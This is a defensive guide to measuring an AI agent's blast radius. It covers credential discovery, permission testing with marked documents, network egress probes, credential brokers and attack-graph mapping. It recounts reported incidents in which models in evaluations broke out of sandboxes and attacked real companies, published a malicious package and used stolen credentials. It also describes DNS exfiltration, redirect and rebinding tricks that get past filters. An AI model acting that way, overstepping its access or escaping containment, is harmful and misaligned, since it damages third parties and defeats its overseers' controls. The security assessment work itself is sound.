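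Neither method shows which files a scope covers in practice. A reply that lists permission to read files could mean the user can open twelve files or twelve thousand. Finding out requires checking the file system's own permissions or running a test.

### Data that needs no key of its own

An agent can read a good deal of data without presenting any credential of its own. It can read files on its host, so a customer list that somebody downloaded in 2023 is as readable as the agent's instructions. On a shared drive, the agent can open whatever the connected user can, including files shared with everyone in the company.

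Many agents save notes from one session in a memory for use in the next. If several people share an agent and its memory, a salary that the bookkeeper mentioned may later turn up in an answer to a sales assistant, because the note doesn't carry the permissions of the payroll file that the figure came from. The assessor should find out who can add to the memory and whose sessions read from it.

In a database, a view is a saved query that looks like a table. PostgreSQL views normally read the underlying tables with their owner's permissions, so an account with no access to the customers table can still read customers' names through a view that includes them. A list of the account's table permissions won't show this access unless it also covers views.

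### Permission checks in search indexes

Search indexes need the most care because they hold copies of documents. A company's search tool typically reads documents through an account with broad access, splits them into passages, and stores the passages for quick retrieval. The original file's permissions don't protect these copies, so the search tool has to enforce those permissions itself.

One way for a search tool to enforce document permissions is to copy them when it indexes the documents. The tool stores with each passage a list of the people and groups who may read it, and filters the results by that list. This is fast, but the list can go out of date. If the tool updates permissions every night, an employee who loses access to a folder at nine in the morning can still find its contents through the agent until that night's update.

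The other way is for the tool to check each result against the user's permissions in the original system at query time. These permissions are current, but the extra requests slow the search. Some tools filter by the stored list first and then check the remaining results.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies describe the same weakness in agents generally. In one of their scenarios, a customer support agent gets broad access at startup and reuses its saved authorisation decisions. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component can then use account-management functions that should have required a new check for each request.

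The worst arrangement does not check each user's permissions. If the agent searches with its own service account, and that account can read the whole index, anyone who can query the agent can retrieve anything in the index. An assessor can test for this by submitting the same question from the accounts of two employees with different permissions. If both get the same results from a folder that only one of them may read, the tool is not applying user permissions.

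### Why an assistant finds what people forgot

Even a perfect check at query time enforces only the permissions that have been set, and in many companies those are wrong. Suppose the shop's bookkeeper shared a spreadsheet of salaries with the whole company in 2022, meaning to share it only with the manager. Nobody noticed for four years, because a colleague would have had to know the file existed or come across its folder.

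With a workplace AI assistant, employees can learn what a file contains without having to find it. A salesperson who asks how pay works at the shop may get an answer drawn from the pay spreadsheet. The assistant matches questions to documents by meaning, so a dull file name no longer hides the spreadsheet, even though nobody's permissions have changed. Removing the spreadsheet from the assistant's index would stop this answer, but anyone with the link could still open the file.

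The agencies give two examples of overly broad permissions: a calendar bot that can see all meetings instead of only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. These examples illustrate a design mistake but don't show how common it is. Neither does the Blueprint issued in May by CERT-In (2026), India's national agency for responding to cyber incidents. According to JSA (2026), an Indian law firm, the Blueprint recognises that companies' use of AI platforms and autonomous agents may create privacy and data governance risks when controls are poor. A company that wants to know how much it has overshared will have to measure it.

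### CERT-In's October warning

CERT-In has since reported cases in which agents read confidential records. An entry in its *Advisories* dated 15 October 2026, rated critical, describes several disclosures by AI model providers. During research and evaluation, their models had gone beyond their assigned tasks, reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data and confidential material.

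The models got in through credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed in application configuration and public code repositories, and through permissive cloud service roles. The organisations learned of the access only because the AI companies reviewed their own records and reported it.

The agents in these cases belonged to outside AI developers and were not the affected companies' own assistants. CERT-In's advisory is therefore poor evidence about oversharing through workplace assistants, but good evidence that agents will use access nobody meant to give them. Kanchwala notes in *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms' Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission* that CERT-In named neither the AI companies nor the organisations affected. The advisory doesn't give the number of either, and disclosures can cover only what the AI companies found in their own reviews.

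CERT-In observed that agents worked out and used the same exposed credential again in separate operations, so an organisation can't assume that an agent found a key by luck. The victims saw nothing, so an absence of alerts is no evidence that a role's permissions are safe.

The advisory also covers criminals who used open-source AI tools to attack Indian companies for money. CERT-In found that these tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. It considers the underlying weaknesses conventional in all the incidents. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) mentions keys exposed in source code, repository histories and configuration files. An assessor can look for these exposed keys without special knowledge of AI.

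### Testing with marked documents

The most convincing way to establish what an agent can read is to test its access with harmless documents. The assessor creates dummy documents for each of the company's sensitivity classes, puts a unique string in each one, and searches for those strings using the agent's access.

Where the test documents go matters more than what they contain. A fake payroll file in a new folder tests only the new folder's permissions. With the owner's agreement, the assessor should put the file in the real payroll folder and have it inherit that folder's permissions. If the agent uses a search index, the assessor also has to wait until the index includes the new documents, or the test will miss access the agent has.

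The assessor should then query the agent in ordinary language, to see what an employee might come across, and call its tools directly with its credentials, to see what those tools allow. If the model declines to open a payroll file but the tool returns it when called directly, the file counts as readable.

The assessor should test writing and deletion separately, using only the marked documents. After each deletion, the assessor should try to restore the document and record how long that took. It is also worth removing the agent's access to one document and searching again every hour to see how long the index keeps returning it. The security team should know about these tests beforehand, and someone has to remove the marked documents afterwards.

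Here are invented results for the shop's sales agent. A server rule stops its database account from deleting rows.

| Class | Marked records | Readable | Writable | Deletable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public: product descriptions in the database | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Internal: orders in the database | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Confidential: customer records in the database and backups | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
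| Restricted: payroll files | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent can therefore read and change records in three of the four classes and delete records in one. The ten deletable records are the backups, which it can reach with the forgotten storage key. The agent can't delete database records, but it can still destroy data there by overwriting everything in any row it can change.

The table counts test records, but the owner of the data will want to know how many real records are exposed. A query can count the rows in a database table without displaying them. If the customers table has 48,000 rows, one permission covers them all, and no rule hides any from the account, the assessor can report 48,000 readable records.

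Files are harder, because each one can have its own permissions. Suppose the assessor puts marked documents in n randomly chosen payroll folders and the agent can read none of them. The largest share of folders that could still be readable, with 95% confidence, is:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent fails to open any of 10 randomly chosen folders, it could still have access to up to about 26% of all the folders, at 95% confidence. With 60 folders, that upper bound falls to about 5%. Oversharing usually comes from one careless click on one file, so even a large sample can miss it. Most shared drives can list every file shared with the whole company, which is a better way to find those cases.

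### Confirmed, inferred or not determined

Each finding needs a label stating its evidence. "Confirmed by test" means that the assessor tried the action using the agent's own access, and the system allowed or refused it. "Inferred from settings" means that policies, scopes or a simulator indicate the result, but nobody has tried the action. "Not determined" covers everything else.

| Finding for the sales agent | Label | Basis |
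|---|---|---|
| It can delete backups | Confirmed by test | It deleted a marked backup on 2 December 2026 |
| It can't delete a bucket | Inferred from settings | The boundary doesn't allow it |
| It can read the email service's key | Inferred from settings | The secret's policy names the user `gallery` |
| It can read old payroll files on the shared drive | Not determined | The search timed out |

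The label "confirmed" or "inferred" applies to one action on one kind of resource, since the same key may have a confirmed permission to read and an inferred permission to delete. Some permissions should stay inferred because testing them would cause harm, such as deleting a live database. Others are easy to confirm. For example, the assessor can create a dummy secret with the same policy as the email service's key and try to read it instead of the real key.

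A refusal shows that access is blocked only if it came from the system that holds the data, and only under the conditions tested. If the model itself refuses, the network fails or a token has expired, the test doesn't show whether the agent has access. According to the technical blog haitmg.pl, since early 2026 AWS error messages have identified the exact policy that blocked a request. If a test fails when the settings suggest the action should work, the message may identify a limit the assessor overlooked.

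If a test request succeeds when the simulator predicted a refusal, the test result is correct for that request. The assessor should still find out why the two differ, because the same mistake may affect other findings.

### Credentials that open other credentials

Some permissions are worth flagging because they let the agent get new credentials. For example, the shop's storage key can read the email service's key in Secrets Manager. With that second key, the agent might be able to send messages to every customer in the shop's name. A list of the storage key's permissions would show this access only as the right to read one secret, which sounds minor.

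The power to create identities should be flagged too. In AWS's documentation on boundaries, an administrator named Zhang can't perform any S3 action himself, but he can create users who can and issue access keys for them. AWS states that delegating these tasks to him amounts to trusting him with S3. A table of Zhang's effective permissions would show "none" for S3, even though he could reach the files through a user he created.

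Less obviously, an agent that can change what a build runner does may get the secrets the runner receives, backups often contain old configuration files, and a mailbox receives password-reset links for other services. Kanchwala recounts that in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face confirmed that the access included several service credentials and some internal datasets, and it replaced the affected secrets.

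For each flagged permission, the assessor should record which credentials it could open and add a row to the list for each one. The permissions in each new row start as unknown, as the storage key's did, and have to be worked out in the same way. This could take weeks for a secrets manager with 300 entries, so it makes sense to start with the secrets the agent can certainly read and to trace the chains that run through them later, in the map of reach.

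## Testing which systems the agent can contact

The shop's agent used the forgotten storage key to delete a marked backup, so the office server can evidently contact the storage provider. To learn what else the server can contact, the assessor reads its network settings and then sends test requests from it. The settings show what somebody meant to allow and list destinations the assessor would never think to try, while the requests show what the network allows that day. If the two disagree, the agent either has a route nobody approved or lacks one that somebody thinks it has.

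### What the settings say

The assessor can collect information about the declared network from seven places. DNS, in the second row, turns names such as example.com into network addresses.

| Setting | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | The networks the host has a path to, including office and partner networks | An administrator may have closed the IPv4 routes and forgotten the IPv6 ones |
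| Name resolution | The DNS servers the host uses, and any filter on them | Lookups may work where connections don't |
| Proxies | The proxy's address and the sites it allows | A program can ignore the proxy setting and try to connect directly |
| Firewall rules | Allowed and blocked addresses and ports | The rules may cover only some of the agent's tools |
| Allowed domains | Every entry, including wildcards | Strangers may have accounts on the same domain |
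| MCP servers | Where each one runs and what it contacts | A remote server has network access of its own |
| Services on the host | Every program that accepts connections, even if only from the same machine | The office firewall doesn't filter traffic within the host |

People often forget to test the services on the agent's host. Many databases and developer tools accept connections only from their own machine, and some therefore require no password. An agent running on that machine can connect to them.

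A firewall built for agents may not cover everything an agent runs. GitHub provides one for its Copilot cloud agent, with a default list of domains from which the agent can download software. According to GitHub, the firewall applies only to programs the agent starts through its command tool, not to MCP servers or to programs that run while the environment is being set up. The assessor therefore has to test each tool separately, as in the search for credentials. Results may also differ between repositories. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains that an organisation can now set the rules centrally, but that by default the rules are still set separately for each repository.

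Where an MCP server runs also affects what the agent can reach. Microsoft's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, registries, and allow lists* distinguishes local servers, which run on the user's machine, from remote ones, which run elsewhere on the network. A firewall on the agent's host can block connections to a remote server, but if it allows them, it can't control what that server contacts on the agent's behalf. If one of the server's tools accepts a web address, the assessor can give it the address of a test page and check the page's log for a visit.

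If a firewall rule was tightened recently, a new test connection may fail while the agent continues to use an old one. AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking* warns that tightening a rule in a security group, AWS's basic firewall for cloud machines, doesn't immediately interrupt tracked connections. On most types of machine, such a connection can by default sit idle for five days before it times out. Restarting the agent before the test avoids most of this problem.

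### One script in three network modes

Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, a cloud service that runs code for AI agents in an isolated environment, shows how much a network's behaviour can differ from its description. AWS's *Resource management* describes the service's three network modes. Sandbox mode gives limited access to AWS services, Public mode gives access to the internet, and VPC mode connects the code to the customer's private network while keeping it isolated from the public internet.

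In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala reports running the same test in each mode on 26 April 2026, then again in VPC mode with a DNS filter.

| Mode | Looking up outside names | Connecting to outside sites | Connecting to AWS services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Failed | Failed | Worked only for S3, out of four services tried |
| Public | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| VPC | Worked | Timed out | Worked for AgentCore, timed out for S3 |
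| VPC with a DNS filter | Failed | Failed | Worked for AgentCore, timed out for S3 |

The private network in the third row had no route to the internet, but code inside it could still look up google.com. AWS runs a DNS server for each private network, and that server forwards lookups to DNS servers on the internet even when the network itself has no route out.

DNS lookups can leak data. A lookup reaches the name server of whoever owns the domain, and the owner can read the whole name. An agent that looks up a name containing an API key has sent the owner the key, even if every connection to the domain fails. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* confirms that these lookups don't pass through its network firewall, and security groups have no effect on them. AWS sells a separate DNS filter for these lookups, which Gebala added. It doesn't filter lookups that a program sends directly to another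 DNS server, so the assessor should test those as well.

Gebala didn't set up a name server to receive data, so the test shows that outside lookups worked but not that a secret would have arrived. To test that, an assessor can look up a made-up name, such as `test-4821`, under a domain the company owns and check whether it appears in the log of that domain's name server.

Documentation can also overstate what an agent can reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that AWS responded to researchers' findings by changing its documentation to say that Sandbox mode allows name resolution. But when Gebala tested that mode, outside names didn't resolve. Gebala thinks AWS had tightened the mode in the meantime. The test took six hours and cost eight cents, but it covered only one region on one day, so a customer should repeat it instead of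 relying on the documentation or Gebala's result.

### The Corvic test plan

Corvic AI ran a more systematic set of probes on Security Vault, a credential broker it makes. The agent's code names a connector, Corvic's term for a stored link to one outside service, and the vault adds the credential to the request. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agent's code could see a credential or get the vault to send one to the wrong place. They ran the tests on 27 September from inside the sandbox where that code runs.

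The main probes were two experiments, each with one connector. One connector was for GitHub and the other was for FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Probe | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | No credentials | 20 variables, none of which looked like a credential |
| 12 common credential files, and folders where platforms put secrets | Nothing there | Nothing there |
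| Metadata addresses for AWS and Google Cloud | No access | No reply within 6 seconds |
| GitHub, through its connector | Success | Success, though the code supplied no credential |
| Three echo services, which send back whatever they receive | Replies with no credential in them | No credential in any reply |
| OpenAI's list of models, an unrelated service that needs a key | Refusal for lack of a key | Refusal for lack of a key |

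The researchers wrote down a yes-or-no expectation for each probe before running it. Any assessor can do the same with little effort. Without a written expectation, the developer can easily explain away a surprising result by saying that the open port was meant to be open.

The GitHub request was a positive control, a probe that should succeed if the test is working. The echo services and the OpenAI request were negative controls, in which no credential should appear. The test needed both kinds. If the sandbox had had no network access, no credential could have reached an echo service, whether or not the vault was working.

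All 16 scored security probes gave the expected result, but the FRED connector didn't work. The vault was set to send the key in a request header, but FRED requires it in the web address, so FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. The researchers recorded this separately because no credential leaked. The failure still weakens the rest of that experiment a little, because nothing in it showed that the vault had attached a working credential to any request. The echo tests with the GitHub connector are better evidence because the vault had a working credential to leak in those tests.

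### Adapting the plan to test reach

In the Corvic experiment, all three echo services replied to the code in the sandbox. The researchers scored this as a pass because the vault had protected the credentials, as it was supposed to. For a network assessment, the replies are the most important result, because they show the code could contact at least three outside servers run by strangers. It could have sent them a customer list as easily as a test message. A company that also wants to keep its data from leaving would count each reply as a failure.

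An assessor who borrows the plan should therefore write down, for each destination, whether the connection should succeed and whether a credential should go with it. The probes should send only made-up data.

The 16 passes are also limited evidence about the vault. The researchers work for Corvic and tested their own product. They chose the probes themselves instead of sampling at random, so the formula used for the payroll folders can't give a maximum failure rate from their perfect score. They ran no repeated trials and used only one connector as a positive control. They acknowledge all this and call the study a functional evaluation, not a certification. They also relied on their own judgement to score how much the vault reduces each threat.

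The metadata result needs the most caution. A request can time out because the address is blocked, the service is slow, or the address isn't in use. AWS and Google use the same IPv4 address for their metadata services, so the two timeouts may amount to a single test. Kenney and colleagues say that a timeout shows only that the service was unreachable during the run. The echo services did reply, which rules out a sandbox with no network.

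The form of the request can also change the result. In Sandbox mode, Gebala sent AWS's metadata address the older kind of request, which needs no session token, and got an error. The newer kind starts by requesting a token, and the address that issues tokens responded normally. An assessor who tried only the older request could have recorded the service as closed. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* also lists an IPv6 address, which a rule written for the IPv4 address won't block. In AWS's container service, a customer can block access to the metadata service in two of the network modes, but AWS says nobody can block it for a container that shares its host's network.

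An explicit refusal doesn't show which component blocked the request. Broadcom's *Connection is refused to get instance metadada from application instances on AWS* describes a case in which the hosting platform's own network rules caused a "connection refused" error for requests to the metadata address. The assessor can often settle such cases by sending the same request from a neighbouring machine that should have access. If it works there but fails from the agent's environment, something between the agent and the service is probably blocking it. If both requests fail, the service may be down.

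### Indirect contact

An agent can affect systems it has no route to by leaving something in a shared location for another system to collect, or by getting a system that can reach them to make a request.

A package mirror is a company's internal copy of a public software registry. Many mirrors fetch a package from the public registry when a program requests one they don't have. An agent that can contact only the mirror can therefore trigger a request to the public registry that contains at least the package's name, and can receive outside code in return.

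On a code-hosting site, the build runners that execute the agent's changes have their own network access, which a firewall on the agent's host can't restrict.

The shop's orders table works like a shared queue, which is a list of jobs that programs leave for one another. Whenever a new row appears in the table, a separate program emails a confirmation, including the customer's comment, to the address in that row. The sales agent's database account can add rows, so the agent can email any text to anyone without contacting a mail server itself.

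Port scans won't find these indirect routes, so the assessor has to find out which other systems read from each place the agent can write to. As with permissions, they can test this with marked data. For example, they can add a test order with a unique string in the comment and an email address they control, then check whether the confirmation email arrives.

Redirects, which are replies that send a program to a different address, can also get around a filter. If the filter checks only the address the agent originally requested, an allowed site can redirect the agent's program to a forbidden one. The assessor can test this with two servers they control, one allowed and one blocked, by making the allowed server redirect to the blocked one.

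A related trick, DNS rebinding, changes the address a name points to after a filter has checked it. The filter looks up the name, finds a harmless outside address and approves the request. The name's owner then switches it to the address of a machine inside the company, and the program connects there when it looks up the name again. A filter can prevent this by connecting to the exact address it approved. Kenney and colleagues tested neither redirects nor rebinding.

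### Allowed domains that strangers share

The most common gap in a list of allowed domains is probably a site where anyone can open an account. Companies allow storage, code-hosting and document-sharing services because they keep their own files there, but an attacker can also keep files at the same domain.

AWS gives the example of a workload that copies sensitive data to an S3 bucket in somebody else's AWS account. A filter that allows S3 by name allows connections to that bucket as well as the company's own. AWS suggests a policy on the private network's connection to S3 that blocks access to any bucket outside the company's organisation. The same gap affects Sandbox mode in AgentCore, where S3 was the only service Gebala could connect to. An attacker who controlled the agent might copy data to an outside bucket if the agent's role had permission to write there, though Gebala didn't try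 this.

To test whether the agent can send data to outside accounts on allowed services, the company can open a second account on each service, unconnected to its main one, and try to upload a marked file to it from the agent's environment. The test should use the agent's existing credentials first and then the second account's, because a planted instruction could include a login. Testing 40 allowed domains this way may take a day. It would be sensible to start with services that offer free accounts.

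### Models that Anthropic told were offline

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which nobody had checked whether the actual network access matched what had been declared. All four occurred during tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an AI security company, had built the test environments. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet.

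In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic describes the three incidents it disclosed on 30 July after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In one, the test's made-up company had the same name as a real website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

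In the remaining July case, Claude Mythos 5 reached outside machines indirectly. The model found instructions for employees of the fictional company to install a Python package that didn't exist. It made a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic now believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its own credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database.

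Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, points out that the model didn't contact those 15 systems and had no information that they existed. The model put the package in a public place, and the systems collected it as part of their routine work. Even a perfect list of the addresses the agent's environment could contact would have included PyPI but not the scanners.

Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. The incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its hacking tests, and found no other cases as serious.

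### Why a connection test would have helped

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that harmful behaviour occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations in these environments, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, someone who watched 1,000 runs would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing an incident. A simple connection test could have revealed the problem before the first run, because an open route exists whether or not the agent uses it. Anthropic says that careful checks of every internet access path would have helped to surface the problem sooner.

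The test would have needed to cover more than the starting machine. Mythos 5 got onto the internet at about its thirtieth action, using credentials it had found during the exercise. A test that didn't use those credentials might have found no route to the internet. The assessor should repeat the connection tests from every machine the agent can log in to, and with any credential that gives access to a proxy or another network.

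Asking the model would not have helped either. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the results of those actions one at a time, without the rest of the session, and the copies judged that 79% of the results likely came from real systems. In July, Anthropic largely accepted the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it said that it should have avoided such strong claims, and that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

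It isn't clear how many environments had the fault. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says each of the three July incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular writes mainly about the company with the matching name, which may explain the difference. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that OpenAI's models were also involved, so the fault affected more than one customer. A customer that relies on a supplier's environment should run its own test instead of assuming that another customer has.

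Environments also change between tests. Irregular had checked that the company name was fictional but missed the real website, which wasn't widely known. It warns that new websites can create new matches at any time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment can contact only the model's own API, unless the test requires more. It also advises them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open.

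A connection test finds only routes that are already open. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July first escaped an environment that OpenAI (2026) had considered highly isolated. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), credentials taken during the intrusion then gave access to several of the company's internal clusters.

### Reading the results

These are invented results for the shop's office server, which isn't a cloud machine.

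| Result | What it establishes | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The database server accepts a connection | The agent has a route to the database | What the agent's account may do there |
| The payroll system times out | It sent no reply during the test | That the firewall blocks it, since it may have been switched off |
| The bookkeeper's computer refuses a connection | No connection was possible on that port | Whether the computer or a firewall refused, or whether other ports are open |
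| The metadata address times out | The agent got no credential from it | That a firewall rule works, because an office server has no metadata service to block |
| The stock system replies that a login is needed | The route is open | That the agent can't find a login for it |
| A database on the server itself answers without a password | The agent can use it without a credential | What data is in it |
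| A made-up name appears in the log of the shop's name server | Data can leave through lookups | That anyone has used this route |
| An echo service replies, with no credential in the reply | The agent can send data to an outside server, and this request carried no credential | That other requests carry none |
| A redirect from an allowed test server to a blocked one fails | The filter stopped this redirect | That it would stop one followed by an MCP server |
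| A marked file reaches a second account at the storage provider | Data can leave through an allowed domain | Whether other allowed domains have the same gap |
| A test order produces a confirmation email | The agent can send text to people outside the shop through the orders table | Whether other programs also act on what the agent writes |

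## Combining the findings into one map of reach

The assessor now has three lists: the credentials an agent can read, what each one permits, and which systems the agent can contact. A chain of access usually depends on all three lists. For example, the shop's storage key leads to the email service's key, but the agent can use that second key only if the office server has a route to the email service. No single list shows this chain. The assessor can find such chains by drawing the findings as a graph, which is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges.

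### Nodes and edges

The nodes are agents, hosts, credentials, principals, systems and data sets. Five kinds of edge join them, and each runs in one direction.

| Edge | From | To | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can read | An agent, host or system | A credential or data set | The sales agent to the storage key |
| Authenticates as | A credential | A principal | The storage key to the user `gallery` |
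| Permits | A system or data set | A principal, for certain actions | The backups to `gallery`, for reading, writing and deleting |
| Has a route to | A host or system | A system | The office server to the storage provider |
| Can instruct | An agent, or data that outsiders can write | An agent | The comments in the orders table to the sales agent |

An agent usually needs both a credential the system accepts and a network route to use a system. The database on the shop's server seems to be an exception because it accepts connections without a password. The assessor can apply the same rule to it by adding a principal called "anyone" and treating every agent as holding that principal's credential.

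Some definitions of blast radius ignore network routes. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on trust and authorisation in agents, describes approaches that count every resource a subject can access in a permission graph. Such a count includes systems the agent cannot contact. Zentera's *AI Agent Blast Radius* treats permission and network reach as separate limits because one can fail without the other. A stolen identity, for example, brings new permissions but no new route. Zentera sells network isolation, so it has a reason to stress routes, but the argument is sound.

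A thief who copies the agent's keys has the same credentials but would use them over different network routes, so it is worth tracing the map twice, once from the agent's host and once from a machine outside the company.

### Following the access

The assessor, or a short program, can then work out transitive reach like this:

```
have   = the agent, its host, and every live credential they can read
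opened = nothing

repeat
    found = nothing
    for each principal p and system s not yet paired in opened
        if  have contains a credential that authenticates as p
        and something in have has a route to s
        and s permits p to do anything
            add the pair (p, s) to opened
            add to found whatever p can read in s
            add s to found, if p can make it run code or send requests
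    add found to have
until a pass opens no new pair
```

Another agent counts as a system here. If p can instruct it in free text, the assessor should assume p can read whatever that agent can read.

The program keeps track of pairs because an agent can get into the same system more than once, with different access each time. An agent might first get into a database with an account that can only read product names, and later find the administrator's password. A program that marked the database as finished after the first visit would miss everything the agent could reach with that password.

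The loop must stop because the number of pairs is finite and the program never removes one. Every pass except the last adds at least one new pair. With 5 principals and 6 systems there are 30 pairs, so the program needs at most 31 passes. The actual number of passes is one more than the number of steps in the longest chain, which is usually far below that limit.

### The assumption that access is never lost

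Security researchers developed this method for software flaws long before AI agents were a security concern. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of the field, traces the term "attack graph" to Phillips and Swiler's 1998 paper, *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*. In their graphs, each node represented a possible state of the whole system during an attack. Each extra yes-or-no fact about the network can double the number of states, so the graphs soon became too big to use.

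*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) proposed giving each fact its own node instead. The paper cites an earlier experiment with five machines and eight kinds of exploit, in which the software ran for two hours and produced a graph of 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Their version of the same problem needs at most 229 nodes. Each exploit has several preconditions, all of which must hold. For example, to copy files with one old program, the attacker needs the program, a command line on the first machine, a connection to the second, and a setting that makes the second trust the first. Their analysis marks everything the attacker can get in one step, then in two, and so on. The loop above does the same with credentials and routes.

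The saving depends on monotonicity, the assumption that an attacker's actions never take away an ability the attacker already has. Ammann and colleagues defend it by citing a laboratory that had been encoding exploits for over a year and found that the assumption could plausibly cover every one it had met. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) also describes it as reasonable in most cases.

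This approach leaves out several ways an agent can lose access. Temporary credentials expire, sometimes before the agent has the route it needs to use them. A login may last only while a developer's editor is connected. Someone may notice the intrusion and revoke the keys, a possibility that Ammann and colleagues say they don't model. An agent can also destroy its own path, for example by deleting the disk that holds the next password.

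All of these make the map overstate reach. For example, it may join a token that works only in the morning to a route that opens only at night. Overstating reach is the safer mistake in an assessment, though paths that depend on timing deserve a note. A missing edge makes the map understate reach, and the program cannot detect that an edge is missing.

### What recent work adds for agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL, an open-source program that derives attack graphs from facts about a network and rules for combining them. The new facts describe which agents take user input, which tools each agent has, and how one agent's output reaches another, either directly or through shared memory. The paper uses the extended program to model attacks on a trip planner and an automatic email responder.

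ATAG also uses a database of attacks that researchers have shown to work against particular versions of language models. The database will go out of date quickly, and the lack of a recorded attack on a new model is weak evidence that the model is safe. An assessor who includes everything the agent could do doesn't need the database to draw the map.

*AgentLens* (2026) records guardrails on the graph as conditions on a path. A path counts as usable if an attacker could satisfy or bypass every guardrail along it. This could help an assessor account for a human approval step, which they might otherwise ignore or treat as impassable. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that is more useful after an incident than before one. It joins a graph of an agent's capabilities to a record of what the agent did in a particular run, then traces forward from an anomaly to see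 whether the anomaly spread into memory or other agents.

Commercial products now draw similar maps. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes one that covers agents built with Microsoft's tools. It comes from the security company SpecterOps, where Shamir runs research and development. The software draws an "acts as" edge only after confirming that an agent uses an identity other than the caller's, and it omits several other kinds of relationship it can't yet collect reliably.

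Omitting uncertain edges is sensible for a product whose customers would otherwise chase false paths, but readers of the finished map can't tell an omitted edge from one that doesn't exist. The assessor can avoid this by labelling each edge as confirmed, inferred or not determined, as was done for permissions, and running the program twice. Running it without the undetermined edges gives a lower figure for reach, and including them gives an upper one.

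### A coding agent's laptop

In an invented example, a software company runs a coding agent on a developer's laptop. A scan finds 40 occurrences of secrets. Their fingerprints show only 6 distinct secrets, and 3 of those still work when tested. One is a token for the site that hosts the company's code, another is a key for cloud storage that contains old test reports, and the third is a token for the hosting provider that serves the company's public help pages. The laptop can contact all three services, so the agent's direct reach is 3 systems.

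The code-hosting token can also edit build workflows, and from there the program finds a chain.

| Pass | Credential | Route from | System opened | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code-hosting token | Laptop | Code-hosting site | Source code and the power to edit build workflows |
| 1 | Storage key | Laptop | Cloud storage | Old test reports |
| 1 | Hosting token | Laptop | Hosting provider | Control of the help pages |
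| 2 | Code-hosting token | Code-hosting site | Build runner | The runner's cloud role |
| 3 | The runner's role | Build runner | Secrets manager | The production database's password |
| 4 | Database password | Build runner | Production database | Customer records |
| 5 | None | None | None | Nothing, so the program stops |

The agent's transitive reach is therefore 6 systems. The laptop has no route to the production database and no password for it, so the developer could say in good faith that the agent has no access to production. Both are available only at the runner.

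Kohler (2026), in *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, gives a similar example from Amazon's cloud. A build pipeline's identity can't administer production, but it can modify a function that runs under a more privileged role. That role can take on a deployment role in another account, which leads to production. Kohler, who works for SpecterOps, calls the scenario representative but gives no figures for how often it occurs.

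### Ranking the changes

To see what a change would achieve, the assessor removes an edge or a credential from the map and runs the program again.

| Change | Systems left | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the code-hosting token | 2 | The code-hosting site and everything behind it |
| Remove workflow editing | 3 | The runner, the secrets manager and the database |
| Block the runner from the secrets manager | 4 | The secrets manager and the database |
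| Stop the runner's role from reading the database password | 5 | The database |
| Revoke the storage key | 5 | The test reports |
| Revoke the hosting token | 5 | The help pages |
| Delete the 34 duplicate copies | 6 | Nothing |

Revoking the code-hosting token reduces reach the most, but a coding agent can't do its job without one. The first step is therefore to remove the agent's ability to edit workflows. The restriction also has to cover the other files that workflows run, such as test scripts, or the reach may stay at 6.

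Three of the changes each leave 5 systems within reach, so the count doesn't rank one above another. Most owners would rather protect customer records than old test reports, so protecting the database password ranks above revoking the storage key. An owner may still revoke the storage key first if nobody uses it and revoking it takes a minute.

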